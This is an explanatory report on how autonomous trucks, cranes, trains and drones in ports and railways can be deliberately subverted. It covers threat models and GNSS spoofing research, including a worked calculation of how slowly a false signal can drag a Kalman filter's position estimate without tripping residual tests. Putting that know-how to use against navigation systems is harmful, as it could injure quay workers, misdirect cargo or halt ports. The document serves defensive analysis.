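# Safety of autonomous drones and robots in ports and railways, and their resistance to deliberate subversion

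## Autonomous machines in ports and railways, and how attack differs from failure

Ports and railways use autonomous machines with nobody on board to move, lift and inspect freight. These include cranes that stack containers, trucks that carry containers between ship and stack, freight trains, and drones that photograph quays, cargo and track. A person in a control room may watch a machine or take it over, but most of the time software reads the sensors, chooses the next action and controls the motors and brakes.

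Safety engineering for these machines developed to deal with accidents caused by broken sensors, software bugs or people walking where nobody expected them. Deliberate subversion differs because an attacker can make a fully working machine do harm by falsifying a position signal, forging a command or altering a job order, and can choose when to do it. Brakes and emergency stops help against both accidents and attacks, but the statistics engineers use to show that a machine is safe enough apply only to accidents.

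### The machines now at work

Most container terminals still run on human labour. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025* lists 76 terminals with some form of operational automation, which is 9.0% of the about 850 terminals of relevant size worldwide. The list is probably incomplete. Automated terminals tend to be larger, averaging 74.7 hectares against 51.7 for all terminals, so they cover 14.7% of the total area.

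In 50 of the 76 terminals, automation covers only the vertical movements in the stacking yard. A gantry crane on rails straddles a block of containers and lifts, sorts and stores them by itself, while people drive the vehicles that feed the block. The other 26 also automate the horizontal movement of containers between quay and stack, and some of these have automatic or remote-controlled quay cranes. The Victoria International Container Terminal in Melbourne, one of the highly automated sites, began using four more automatic container carriers in 2026, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Victoria International Container Terminal Deploys Hybrid Automatic Container Carriers* (2026).

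American ports have automated less. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the ten largest US container ports all use software to track or communicate container movements, but only four use automated equipment to load, unload or move containers. A few terminal operators interviewed for GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024) said they could stack containers more densely, while others found the automated equipment slower than conventional equipment. The operators agreed that automation can protect workers by keeping people and machines apart.

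Automated guided vehicles, the older kind of driverless carrier, depend on that separation. They follow fixed routes in a part of the terminal that people normally stay out of. Autonomous terminal trucks can work without the separation because their sensors and software are meant to cope with other traffic. The main European example is the Port of Felixstowe, Britain's largest container port. According to Cracknell (2026), in *UK ports must move beyond automation trials to seize a global opportunity*, its driverless trucks have worked alongside visiting hauliers and manually driven vehicles since June 2023. Cracknell directs programmes at Zenzic, a government-backed body that promotes self-driving transport in the UK.

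Felixstowe bought its trucks in batches from the Shanghai company Westwell. The first 34 went to the port's Trinity Terminal, and a second order for 34 doubled the fleet, according to Highways News' *Port of Felixstowe expands autonomous truck fleet*. In July 2026 the port announced a third order that brings the total to 100, implying 32 more trucks. The port and Westwell had signed an agreement for the same number in 2023, according to Shanghai Hongqiao One-Stop Service Center for Overseas Talents' *UK's largest container port adopts self-driving trucks from Changning* (2025).

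It is less clear how many of the 100 trucks were working that July. The port's release, which the supplier, Westwell, republished as *Port of Felixstowe Expands Autonomous Truck Fleet to 100 Units* (2026), announces an order, but in it Westwell's chairman speaks of 100 trucks "in operation". A photograph caption in Port Strategy's *Felixstowe scales autonomous truck fleet* (2026) places the third batch at the port already. The safest reading is that 100 is the number of trucks bought.

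*Port of Felixstowe expands autonomous truck fleet to 100* (Salisbury, 2026) describes the trucks as battery-electric and says they carry containers between the quayside, the stacks and other working areas, always inside the port. The newest ones combine several cameras with a 128-line lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses along 128 scanning lines. A private 5G mobile network, used only by the port, connects trucks, control systems and terminal infrastructure. The port has a hundred vehicles of closely related design, from one supplier, on one radio network. This makes them easier to maintain and supervise, but a single weakness may be present in all of them.

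Other British ports are likely to follow the mixed-traffic model, adding driverless vehicles a few at a time among the existing traffic. PD Teesport has agreed a £3.81 million deal with Westwell for its own fleet. Cracknell reports that more than 95% of UK ports have old infrastructure and little room to build, so they cannot rebuild a whole terminal around driverless vehicles. The study that Zenzic commissioned from the engineering consultancy WSP also found gaps in cybersecurity readiness, a finding made somewhat more credible by the fact that Zenzic exists to speed up adoption.

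The operator of a remotely operated crane sits in an office, watches camera pictures and works the controls over a network. HHLA, which runs the Altenwerder terminal in Hamburg, put remote-controlled rail gantry cranes into service there in 2026, as Port Strategy reported that August. The terminal also has a new private 5G network, which Deutsche Telekom's *5G Campus Network for Automated Port Operations in Hamburg* presents as a foundation for autonomous logistics. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Future skills for digital ports and remote crane operations* (2026) points out that remote control exposes operational technology, the computers and networks that move physical equipment, to threats that a crane with a driver in its cab largely avoids. It adds that existing qualifications and apprenticeships matched few of the jobs that such cranes will need.

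The largest example on railways is AutoHaul, mining company Rio Tinto's driverless ore railway in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. Rio Tinto made its first driverless delivery in July 2018, when three locomotives hauled about 28,000 tonnes of iron ore more than 280 kilometres to the port of Cape Lambert while operators watched from Perth, over 1,500 kilometres away. The system became fully operational in June 2019. The trains are 2.4 kilometres long. According to Hitachi Rail's *A critical 24/7 operation*, an average return trip covers 800 kilometres and takes about 40 hours, including loading and unloading.

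Company officials quoted by the trade journalist Sneider said the network had 57 trains, 221 locomotives and 1,900 kilometres of track, while a Rio Tinto manager in Monash University's *Monash Institute of Railway Technology and Rio Tinto sign railway research* put its length at 2,000 kilometres. The railway is remote, but its trains pass through 42 public level crossings, according to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*.

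Inspection drones are lighter and collect information instead of carrying cargo. PierNext's *The new laws of robotics set foot on port logistics* describes drones that have flown over the port of Antwerp several times a day since 2019, beyond the pilot's line of sight and controlled remotely from a pilot's station. The port has also developed image-recognition tools that find fuel spills and floating debris, and it expects quicker detection to reduce a clean-up bill of more than a million euros a year. Railways fly similar aircraft along their lines to inspect track, bridges and overhead wires. Ports have also begun to use uncrewed patrol boats. In Laursen's *Autonomous Vehicles Solve (and Create) Problems for Ports* (2026), an analyst names Rotterdam, Hamburg and Singapore among the quickest to adopt them.

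### One container move through the control loop

These machines differ in size and purpose, but nearly all of them follow a similar cycle. For example, suppose a quay crane has just lifted a container off a ship and an autonomous terminal truck has to take it to a stack.

The move starts with a job order. The terminal operating system, the software that records where every container is and where it should go, assigns the container a slot in the yard. The dispatch system then picks a free truck, gives it a route and sends it a pickup point, a destination and perhaps a list of lanes over the radio network. The truck cannot use its own sensors to check whether the container should go to that destination.

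The truck needs to know its position to follow the route. Satellite positioning (GNSS), such as GPS or Galileo, can provide it, but steel cranes and high stacks block or reflect the signals. Designers therefore add counters on the wheels, inertial sensors that measure acceleration and turning, and often a lidar whose readings the software compares with a stored map. The software combines the satellite and sensor data into one best estimate of position, heading and speed, usually with a measure of its uncertainty.

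The truck detects obstacles at the same time. Software turns lidar points and camera images into a list of objects, such as a stationary trailer, a haulier's lorry or a person on foot, with a position and speed for each. The truck may hit an object that the software misses, and it brakes needlessly when the software reports one that does not exist.

The planner is software that takes the job, the position and the list of objects, and computes a path and a speed for the next few seconds. It might make the truck slow down behind the lorry, wait for the lorry to clear the lane, or stop. The command stage translates that plan into a steering angle, a motor force and a brake pressure, and sends these over the truck's onboard network to the units that carry them out. A remote operator who takes over sends the same kind of commands by radio.

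Then the truck moves, the sensors measure the result and the cycle begins again. The truck receives one job order per move, but it repeats the steps from position to motion many times a second. At 25 kilometres an hour it covers about seven metres a second, so there is little time to notice an error.

The repetition corrects small errors. If the truck drifts to the left, the next position estimate shows the drift and the planner steers right. But if the estimate is wrong, the same correction moves the truck off course. For example, if the estimate is one metre to the left of the truck's true position, the planner steers right until the estimate is on the centre line of the lane. The truck is then one metre too far to the right, even though the planner, steering and brakes have all worked as designed.

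A safety controller runs alongside this loop. It is a simple, separately verified component that can overrule the autonomous system. It checks a few conditions, such as whether something is within braking distance, whether the speed is above a limit, or whether an expected signal has stopped arriving. If a check fails, it cuts the drive and applies the brakes, which brings the truck to its safe state, usually standing still. Engineers can test the controller thoroughly because it does so little, but its simplicity also limits what it can detect. It can react to a person in front of the truck, but it can't detect that the container is on its way to the wrong stack.

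The loop differs on other machines. On AutoHaul, staff in Perth set the route, then computers on the train and in the operations centre take over, according to Rail Skills Hub. A train can be located by its distance along the track alone, but it cannot steer around anything, and a loaded ore train needs a long distance to stop. Its safety depends largely on keeping the track ahead clear, so signalling and level crossings matter as much as any sensor on the locomotive. On a remotely operated crane, a person does the planning and knows only what the cameras and network deliver, so a false picture or a late command can mislead even a skilled operator, much as a false position misleads an automated planner.

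### Why failure statistics do not cover an attacker

Engineers often fit duplicate parts to protect a machine against failures. Suppose a truck has two position sensors, and each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, meaning that it reports a wrong position and the rest of the system accepts it. A sensor that stops reporting causes less trouble, because software can detect the missing signal.

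The chance that a given sensor fails dangerously in a given hour is 1 in 100,000, or 10⁻⁵. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is the product:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion.

Real sensors share a power supply, a software version, a maintenance team and the weather. Suppose that 2% of dangerous failures come from a cause that strikes both sensors together. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor. The chance that both fail in the same hour then becomes:

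0.02 × 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁷, or 2 in 10 million.

Independent double failures still occur, but at roughly 1 in 10 billion they hardly change the total. A small shared cause has made a double failure about 2,000 times more likely. Adding a third sensor of the same type would help little. In theory, the chance of three independent failures in one hour falls to 10⁻¹⁵, but the chance of a shared cause making all three fail remains about 2 in 10 million.

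A fleet of 100 trucks, each working 6,000 hours a year, accumulates 600,000 hours a year. A double failure would occur somewhere in the fleet about once in 17,000 years at a rate of 1 in 10 billion per hour, and about once in eight years at 2 in 10 million per hour.

The lower figure also holds only if somebody notices and repairs the first failure within the hour. If a failed sensor can go unnoticed until an inspection every 1,000 hours, each sensor has about a 1 in 100 chance of failing between inspections, and both fail in about one in 10,000 of these periods. That averages 1 in 10 million per hour, a thousand times the lower figure, even if the failures have no shared cause.

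Redundancy calculations therefore need care even when nobody means harm, but none of these figures accounts for an attacker who deceives both sensors at once. The 2% would come from records of past breakdowns, such as wet connectors, bad calibration and software faults. If both sensors are satellite receivers, a single false signal can mislead both, and the chance that both go wrong during a successful attack is close to 1. The receivers' reliability makes no difference, because a receiver that works correctly still computes a wrong position from a false signal.

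A rough formula shows which numbers an assessor would need:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt works × harm when it works.

Hardware failure rates don't provide any of the three terms. Experiments can measure the second, the chance that an attempt succeeds, at least for a known attack on a known machine. The number of attempts depends on motive, opportunity and the likelihood of getting caught, and it can jump when somebody publishes a method or a conflict begins. It also depends on the chance of success, since people are more likely to try attacks they expect to work.

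Attacks also differ from failures in their timing. If someone is close enough to a truck to be hurt during 1% of its working time, about 99 in 100 random failures will happen with nobody in reach. An attacker who can watch the yard can wait until someone is close enough to be hurt.

An attack can also affect many vehicles at once, unlike a worn part. If a sensor wears out on one truck in a fleet of 100, the other 99 keep working. But a false satellite signal may reach every truck within range, and an attacker may be able to exploit a flaw in shared software on all 100 in the same minute. Spare vehicles protect well against wear, but they add little protection against these attacks if they have the same flaw.

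A clean operating record has the same limits. If a fleet has run for N hours without a dangerous failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true rate of dangerous failures is below about 3/N per hour. After 600,000 hours, that upper bound is 5 in a million per hour. Showing that the rate is below 2 in 10 million per hour would take 15 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 25 years of the imaginary fleet's work. Even that record would cover only the conditions in which the fleet had run. If nobody attacked the trucks during those years, it would not show how they would respond to an attack.

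Redundancy still helps against attackers, provided that the sensors rely on different physics. An attacker who wants to divert a truck that uses both satellite positioning and a lidar map has to falsify both by the same amount and in the same direction, which is much harder than sending one false signal. A reliability calculation leaves out this benefit because it has no term for how hard the sensors are to deceive.

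Comparing two sensors also makes a truck easier to stop deliberately, because the cautious choice when they disagree is to stop. With the failure rates above, one sensor or the other fails about twice in 100,000 hours, which means some twelve stops a year across the fleet, a nuisance at most. But an attacker now needs to disturb only one sensor to stop the truck, and the more cross-checks designers add, the more ways there are to trigger a stop.

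### Injury, misdirected cargo and stoppage

Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on the harm in question. Safety engineers have studied injuries the longest, such as a truck striking a person or a crane setting its load down on someone. An attack can usually injure someone only if the main system makes a dangerous movement and the safety controller fails to prevent it. An attack through a sensor that both systems share can cause both failures without tampering with the controller.

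An attacker can misdirect cargo without making a vehicle drive dangerously. A truck with a falsified job order can keep to its lane, give way to pedestrians and deliver a container of cocaine or electronics to a place where an accomplice can open it. The obstacle sensors and safety controller have nothing to react to. Protection has to come from the records and permissions behind the job order, in particular from authorisation, which checks that each action belongs to the job the machine was given.

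Stoppage is generally the easiest outcome for an attacker to cause, because designers make these machines stop when they cannot confirm that it is safe to continue. An attacker can block a radio link, disturb a sensor or shut down the dispatch system, and each truck then stops, as designed. One halted truck causes little disruption, but a hundred at Britain's largest container port would leave ships and hauliers waiting, and a blocked ore railway would cut mines off from their ports.

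Measures against one harm can make another worse. A truck that stops at the slightest disagreement between sensors is less likely to hurt anyone but easier to immobilise. Letting it continue on doubtful data would reverse both effects. Stopping is also not safe for every machine, because a drone in flight has to land somewhere. A claim that a system "fails safely" usually concerns injury, not how long the port would be out of action.

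### Who might attack, and with what

A threat model is a statement of which attackers a system is meant to withstand. It describes each attacker by goal (the outcome they want), access (what they can reach, such as a radio channel, a login or the vehicle itself), knowledge (how well they understand the machine and the site) and resources (including money, time, skill and helpers). Calling a truck "secure" means very little without a threat model, because a measure that stops one attacker may not stop another.

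Four types of attacker cover most of what a port or railway has to consider.

| Attacker | Goal | Likely access | Knowledge | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief or smuggler | A particular container in a particular place, unnoticed | A bought login, a bribed worker, a lorry with a valid booking | Container numbers and yard routine; little about vehicle software | Moderate, in proportion to the cargo |
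| Extortionist | Payment for restoring service | Office computers or a supplier's remote connection, from any country | Good on ordinary computer networks, often weak on vehicles and cranes | Ready-made criminal tools, a limited budget for each target |
| Saboteur or state | Delay, damage or injury at a chosen time | Potentially any route, including radio signals and suppliers | Can study the machine for months | Large for a state, small for a lone saboteur |
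| Insider | Money, revenge, or relief from threats | A badge, a valid login, maintenance equipment | Detailed, including which alarms colleagues ignore | Small alone, considerable with outside help |

A smuggler wants the port to keep running, because if trucks stop or collide, investigators arrive and the container may never leave. The smuggler's best attack is therefore one that looks like an ordinary job. Criminals have already broken into port computers to find and collect containers with hidden drugs, and driverless trucks would give them a way to move the containers too. Such an attack will not show up in counts of stops and collisions, but operators might detect it by comparing the moves trucks made with the moves customers ordered.

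An extortionist needs the victim to notice the attack, and stopping a fleet of trucks achieves that. The attacker may be able to do this without understanding how the trucks work, by disabling the dispatch system that assigns their jobs. Extortionists also want to be paid, which gives them a reason to keep the damage reversible. But this does little to protect people on the quay, because an intruder who switches off computers without knowing what they control can injure someone by accident.

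Saboteurs and states do not need a profit, so the cost of an attack deters them less. Laursen describes a wartime case in which Ukraine's security service reported, in December 2025, that its underwater drone had struck a submarine in the Russian port of Novorossiysk. The attackers had probably also hacked the harbour cameras, which gave them live pictures of the strike. Cameras that staff use to supervise trucks could similarly help an intruder choose when to act, although a wartime strike on a warship is not a measure of the risk to a container terminal in peacetime.

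Insiders already have access, so defences meant to keep outsiders out are less effective against them. Authentication, which verifies who sent a message and that it was not altered, stops a stranger with a radio but not a dispatcher who sends a harmful order with a valid login. Limiting what any one person may order and requiring a second person's approval for unusual moves are more effective against insiders. Other attackers can also work through insiders. For example, a smuggler can bribe a crane operator, and a state can recruit a technician at a supplier.

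The setting changes what each attacker can reach. On a closed quay with automated guided vehicles, an outsider has to cross a fence to get near a machine. At Felixstowe, hauliers routinely drive among the autonomous trucks, so a person with a valid booking can come within metres of their sensors. The private 5G network can keep that person's devices off the port's communications, but it does not control what the cameras, lidar and satellite receivers pick up. Cracknell expects driverless trucks to be used next on short trips between ports and nearby depots, logistics parks and rail freight terminals. Anyone can get that close to a truck on a public road without a booking.

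## How a machine knows where it is, and how false position signals mislead it

A driverless terminal truck has to determine its position to within a few tens of centimetres to stay in its lane. The sensors it combines never agree exactly, so its software has to tolerate some disagreement. The most effective attacks on positioning keep the disagreement they cause within that tolerance.

### Finding a position among steel stacks

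A positioning satellite broadcasts its position and the time it sent the signal. The receiver measures the delay and multiplies it by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. It needs signals from at least four satellites to solve for its three coordinates and its clock error. A timing error of a billionth of a second changes the distance by 30 centimetres. Ground stations at known positions send corrections that let a good receiver locate itself to within centimetres under an open sky.

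Satellite receivers in a container terminal rarely have a clear view of the sky. A stack of five containers is about 13 metres high and blocks signals from satellites near the horizon. A signal that bounces off a crane travels further than a direct one, so the receiver overestimates its distance from the satellite, and the error changes whenever the vehicle or the crane moves. Relying on satellites there without a second system is "highly inadvisable", according to a 2021 article in the trade magazine UST about Kalmar's driverless straddle carriers, which lift a container between their legs.

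Wheel and inertial sensors need no outside signal. The software starts from a known point and adds up the measured distance and turns, a method called dead reckoning. Small errors also accumulate. If the wheel count is wrong by 1%, the truck's estimated position is off by a metre after 100 metres.

Matching lidar readings to a stored map can give a position accurate to centimetres, but rain, fog and outdated maps make the match worse. This method is difficult to use in a container yard because a stack of containers on the morning's map may be gone by the afternoon.

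Buried transponders are radio tags set beneath the lane at known positions. A reader on the underside of the vehicle detects each tag as the vehicle passes over it. Kalmar needs thousands of tags for a terminal, so they are expensive to install, but they are cheap to run. Kalmar also offers a network of ground-based radio transmitters, supplied by the Australian company Locata, which work like positioning satellites but at close range. A customer can have both systems on the same carrier.

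Trains have an easier task because they only need their distance along the track. A beacon between the rails transmits its identity to a train passing over it, and the train counts wheel turns from there. A 1% error in the count puts the train's estimated position off by ten metres after a kilometre, and the next beacon corrects it.

### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver reports its position only intermittently or not at all. The truck's software can detect the gap, continue briefly on dead reckoning and then stop the truck. Spoofing replaces the signals with false ones, and the receiver continues to report positions that look normal. Spoofing is possible because the format of civil satellite signals is public and most of these signals carry no proof of origin.

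False positions can move a truck sideways. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) also describes attacks that make a moving vehicle appear stationary, or a stationary one appear to move.

### How a Kalman filter combines the sensors

Most positioning software uses a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of position and of how uncertain that estimate is. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found that 14 of 18 papers on combined positioning from leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019 used this filter.

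The filter repeats two steps. Take the truck's sideways position in its lane as an example. In the predict step, the filter adds the movement that the wheel and inertial sensors have measured to the last estimate. These sensors are imperfect, so the uncertainty grows:

P⁻ = P + Q

P is the variance of the last estimate (the square of its typical error), Q is the variance that the movement adds, and P⁻ is the variance of the prediction.

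In the correct step, the satellite receiver reports a position z. The filter compares it with the predicted position x⁻ and moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

residual: r = z − x⁻

gain: K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R)

new estimate: x = x⁻ + K × r

new variance: P = (1 − K) × P⁻

R is the variance of the receiver's error. The gain K lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the filter moves its estimate towards each new reading from the receiver. Suppose the prediction is typically wrong by 4.5 centimetres and the receiver by 9. The variances are then about 0.002 and 0.008 square metres and the gain is 0.2, so the estimate moves a fifth of the way towards each reading.

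Before using a reading, the filter usually checks whether the residual r is plausible. For a genuine reading, the residual has variance S = P⁻ + R, here 0.01, so its standard deviation is 0.1 metres. The chi-square test rejects a reading if r²/S is too large. For genuine readings of a single coordinate, r²/S is below 6.63 in 99% of cases. With 6.63 as the limit, a reading passes if it lies within √6.63 × 0.1, or about 0.26 metres, of the prediction.

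### How far an attacker can drag the estimate

This test catches a false signal that shifts the reported position by 50 metres at once. But an attacker can pass it by keeping the false position 0.25 metres to the left of each prediction. Each correction then moves the estimate 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 metres to the left, and the next prediction starts from the shifted estimate, so the shifts add up. At ten updates a second, the estimate moves about 0.5 metres to the left each second, and the steering takes the truck the same distance to the right. A truck 2.5 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide has only half a metre to spare on each side.

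The example favours the attacker because it assumes that the attacker knows the filter's prediction, that the false signal adds no noise, and that no second position sensor corrects the estimate.

A stricter threshold limits the attack more, as *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (2016) shows for a detector at a road junction. It also rejects more genuine readings. Even the 99% threshold rejects one genuine reading in a hundred, or one every ten seconds. This does no harm if the filter just ignores the reading, but if every rejection stopped the truck, the truck would be useless. To limit false stops to one a day, the designer would have to raise the limit to about 0.49 metres, and the attacker could then shift the estimate by almost a metre a second.

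Adding up the residuals works much better against a constant push. Without an attack, residuals point left about as often as right, so their sum grows slowly. After n readings, its typical size is 0.1 × √n metres. A constant push of 0.25 metres adds up to 0.25 × n metres. After two readings the sum is 0.50 metres, above the 99% limit of 2.58 × 0.1 × √2, or 0.36 metres. The test therefore detects the attack after a fifth of a second, when the estimate has moved only ten centimetres.

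The attacker can respond by pushing more gently. Each correction equals the gain times the residual, so the total drag equals the gain times the sum of the residuals. A limit on the sum is therefore also a limit on the drag:

largest undetected drag after n readings = 0.2 × 2.58 × 0.1 × √n ≈ 0.05 × √n metres

| Time since the attack began | Largest drag if the filter tests each reading alone | Largest drag if it also tests the sum |
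|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.5 m | 0.16 m |
| 10 seconds | 5 m | 0.5 m |
| 100 seconds | 50 m | 1.6 m |

A drift of under two centimetres a second can therefore still take the truck out of its lane in less than two minutes. Adding up residuals for longer does not solve the problem, because the test in effect compares the satellite positions with dead reckoning, which also drifts.

Sensors also have errors that always point the same way, for example from a worn tyre or a slightly misaligned gyroscope. At 25 kilometres an hour, a heading error of 0.3 degrees looks like a sideways drift of nearly four centimetres a second. A system designed to tolerate such errors will also tolerate a false position signal that drifts at the same rate. Staff are unlikely to notice the drift either. UST reports that one person may supervise 40 to 50 Kalmar carriers and normally does not see their navigation data.

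### The Texas drone and yacht

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin showed that false signals can move real vehicles. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes their test at White Sands Missile Range in June 2012, to which the US Department of Homeland Security had invited them. A drone about 1.5 metres long hovered some 18 metres above the ground. The false signals came from a hilltop 620 metres away, although *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (University of Texas at Austin, 2012) gives the distance as about a kilometre. The signals made the receiver report that the drone was climbing, so the autopilot flew it downwards. A safety pilot stood by to keep it from going out of control.

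The drone's separate altimeter did not protect it from the false satellite signals. Its filter took height from the altimeter and ignored the satellite height, but it used the satellite receiver's vertical speed in the predict step, and the false speed was enough to bring the drone down. A designer counting independent sensors therefore has to check every place where satellite data enters the filter, including speed and time.

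Shepard and colleagues found it easy to make a drone crash but hard to steer it precisely, because the attacker has to know the drone's true position to within metres at all times. *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* tested newer commercial drones from DJI and Autel in a closed chamber and found that they were still vulnerable, but that a complete takeover also required careful manipulation.

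*Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* describes a test a year later, in June 2013, in which Bhatti and Humphreys misled the navigation of the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. They used equipment on board, with the captain's agreement. They first made the reported position drift sideways at half a metre a second, which could pass for an ocean current. The captain steered to keep the reported position within 200 metres of the planned line, which moved the yacht itself in the opposite direction. Once the yacht was 200 metres off course, they raised the false drift to two metres a second. At 700 metres they stopped it, and the yacht continued parallel to its planned track.

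Afterwards they ran the recorded data through a residual test that compared the satellite position with dead reckoning every 250 seconds. They repeated the test with five different starting times. It never detected the slow drift before the yacht was 200 metres off course, and it detected the fast drift before 700 metres in four of the five runs. The yacht's speed sensor was broken, so the test had to assume a constant speed of 15 knots.

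Bhatti and Humphreys also calculated how often to run such a test. If it runs too often, each residual looks harmless, but if it runs too rarely, the attacker can finish between checks. For a ship with a safety margin of three kilometres, the best interval was about 100 minutes, and even then the worst-case attack succeeded undetected about 67% of the time. With a margin of seven kilometres, the risk was close to zero. A terminal truck measures its own movement far better than a ship in a current, but its safety margin is thousands of times smaller.

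### Learning what a monitor tolerates

Monitors on drones and ground robots allow some deviation from the planned path because wind and friction cause it. In a 2019 study, Pritam Dash, Karthik Pattabiraman and colleagues at the University of British Columbia built software that learned how much deviation a given monitor allowed and then kept its attacks within that limit. The university reports that they tried three types of attack on real and simulated vehicles. The vehicles crashed, missed their targets or finished their missions much later than planned, and the most common detection techniques caught none of the attacks.

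The late finishes are especially relevant to a port. If an attacker slowed every truck in a fleet by a few per cent, each truck would look normal on its own, and managers might blame congestion. The researchers proposed thresholds that adjust automatically, allowing a vehicle less deviation in calm air than in a gale. This would limit an attacker more on most days, although the attacker could still wait for bad weather.

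### FusionRipper and the limits of combining sensors

A second position sensor should make slow dragging much harder, because it keeps correcting the position estimate. Shen and colleagues tested this on software from Baidu Apollo, a Chinese self-driving system used in taxis. The software combines satellite positioning, a lidar map and inertial sensors, with a typical error of about five centimetres.

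The researchers first calculated how far an attacker could shift the car's position estimate in each ten-second stretch of a four-minute recorded drive in California. In 71% of the stretches, even the best attack shifted it by less than half a metre, while forcing a car off an ordinary local road would take about 0.9 metres. In a simulated drive without sensor noise, the error never exceeded eight centimetres. The lidar supplied five positions for every satellite position and quickly corrected each shift.

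But in 14% of the stretches the error went beyond two metres, and it grew exponentially. This happened mostly when the lidar matched the map poorly and the filter's position estimate was already uncertain. In the gain formula, that uncertainty is a large P⁻, which makes K large, so the filter follows the satellite receiver more closely. Once the estimate had moved far enough, the chi-square test rejected the correct lidar positions as outliers, and nothing was left to correct the error.

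FusionRipper, the attack that Shen and colleagues built on this finding, waits for such a moment and then increases the error quickly. They tested it on six recorded drives. Given two minutes, it shifted the position estimate far enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. The attack took less than 35 seconds on average.

Those rates apply when the attacker has found the best settings for each drive. With settings learned beforehand in at most half a day, the average rates were 84.2% and 80.7%. The study also assumes that the attacker can follow the car, track it precisely and control what its receiver reports. The researchers used recorded sensor data and simulated the car's response, so no real car was driven off a road.

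Applying the result to ports takes some inference, but ports have several of the conditions it depends on. Stacks change during the day, which makes a lidar map less reliable, cranes disturb satellite reception, and at Felixstowe hauliers can follow the driverless trucks at close range. A terminal operator could use the logs its trucks already produce to check how often, and where in the yard, their filter becomes uncertain.

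Later research has confirmed both parts of the finding. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, cites benchmarks in which combining sensors makes vehicles more robust against attacks on one sensor, but it notes that attacks that adapt to the filter can still bias the result.

*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) proposes comparing manoeuvres as well as coordinates. If the satellite positions imply a left turn while the cameras show the vehicle driving straight, one of them is wrong. This comparison should expose an attack that sends a vehicle down the wrong road. It is less likely to expose a slow sideways drift, because at 25 kilometres an hour a drift of five centimetres a second changes the direction of travel by less than half a degree.

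Other research addresses what the vehicle does after an attack is detected. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022), also from the University of British Columbia, uses a diagnosis of the attack to guide recovery.

### How many corrupted sensors a machine can tolerate

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) proved that a machine can always work out its true state from its sensor readings only if an attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors. If half the sensors indicate one position and half another, no software can determine from the readings which half is correct.

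The exact condition for tolerating q corrupted sensors is stricter. Any two different states of the machine must produce different readings on more than 2q sensors at some point during the measurements. Under this condition, almost all combinations of machine and sensors can tolerate corruption in fewer than half their sensors, which means at most one out of three or four and two out of five.

A truck can easily be one of the exceptions. If its three sensors are a satellite receiver, a lidar with a map and a wheel sensor, it cannot tolerate even one false position. The wheel sensor measures only speed and gives the same reading wherever the truck is, so two possible positions differ on just two sensors, which is not more than 2 × 1. The truck can notice that the receiver and the lidar disagree, but it cannot tell which one is wrong. A transponder reader would solve the problem by adding a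 third independent position, but a second satellite receiver would not, because one false signal corrupts both receivers.

The theorem also assumes that the machine moves according to a known linear model, that uncompromised sensors have no noise, and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. The false readings can take any value. *Attack-Resilient H2, H-infinity, and L1 State Estimator* (2018) extends the idea to noisy sensors. It similarly requires that the remaining sensors still be sufficient after any 2q of them are removed. But it guarantees only that the error stays within a bound, and a truck could leave its lane if that bound is too large.

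Finding the corrupted sensors can also take a lot of computing. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) treats it as a combinatorial problem, in which the number of possible sets of corrupted sensors grows very quickly with the number of sensors. This matters for a power grid with hundreds of sensors, but a truck with five has only ten possible pairs to check.

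### Interference near ports in 2025 and 2026

The best public measurements come from ships, which regularly broadcast their satellite positions by radio. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. It also used a Kalman filter, and looked for ships that were more than five kilometres from their predicted position, moved impossibly fast or appeared on land. It found 17,936 such episodes on 2,663 vessels, with a median length of 40 minutes.

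The episodes clustered in 31 areas. The researchers found strong evidence of spoofing in 22 of these, and documented incidents supported this finding in 13 of the 22. The number of vessels counted as affected depends heavily on the criteria used. In the Black Sea, where the interference centred on Sevastopol, Sochi and Novorossiysk, the count was 902 under strict criteria and 2,297 under loose ones. Near the Panama Canal, the count for a single day's episode ranged from 9 to 559.

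To check for false alarms, Raymaker and colleagues also examined 22 of the world's busiest ports, none of which had reported spoofing. The median share of flagged vessels was below 0.1%, and no port exceeded 1%. This suggests that Rotterdam, Singapore and Los Angeles had no large-scale spoofing that winter. The five-kilometre threshold was far too large to detect errors of a metre or two, which would matter to a truck.

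The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 after a spoofing incident and stayed there for more than five weeks. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) places the grounding off the port of Jeddah. Raymaker and colleagues found false tracks at the same latitude, to the fifth decimal place, in data from January 2025, so anyone monitoring the area could have warned ships months before the grounding.

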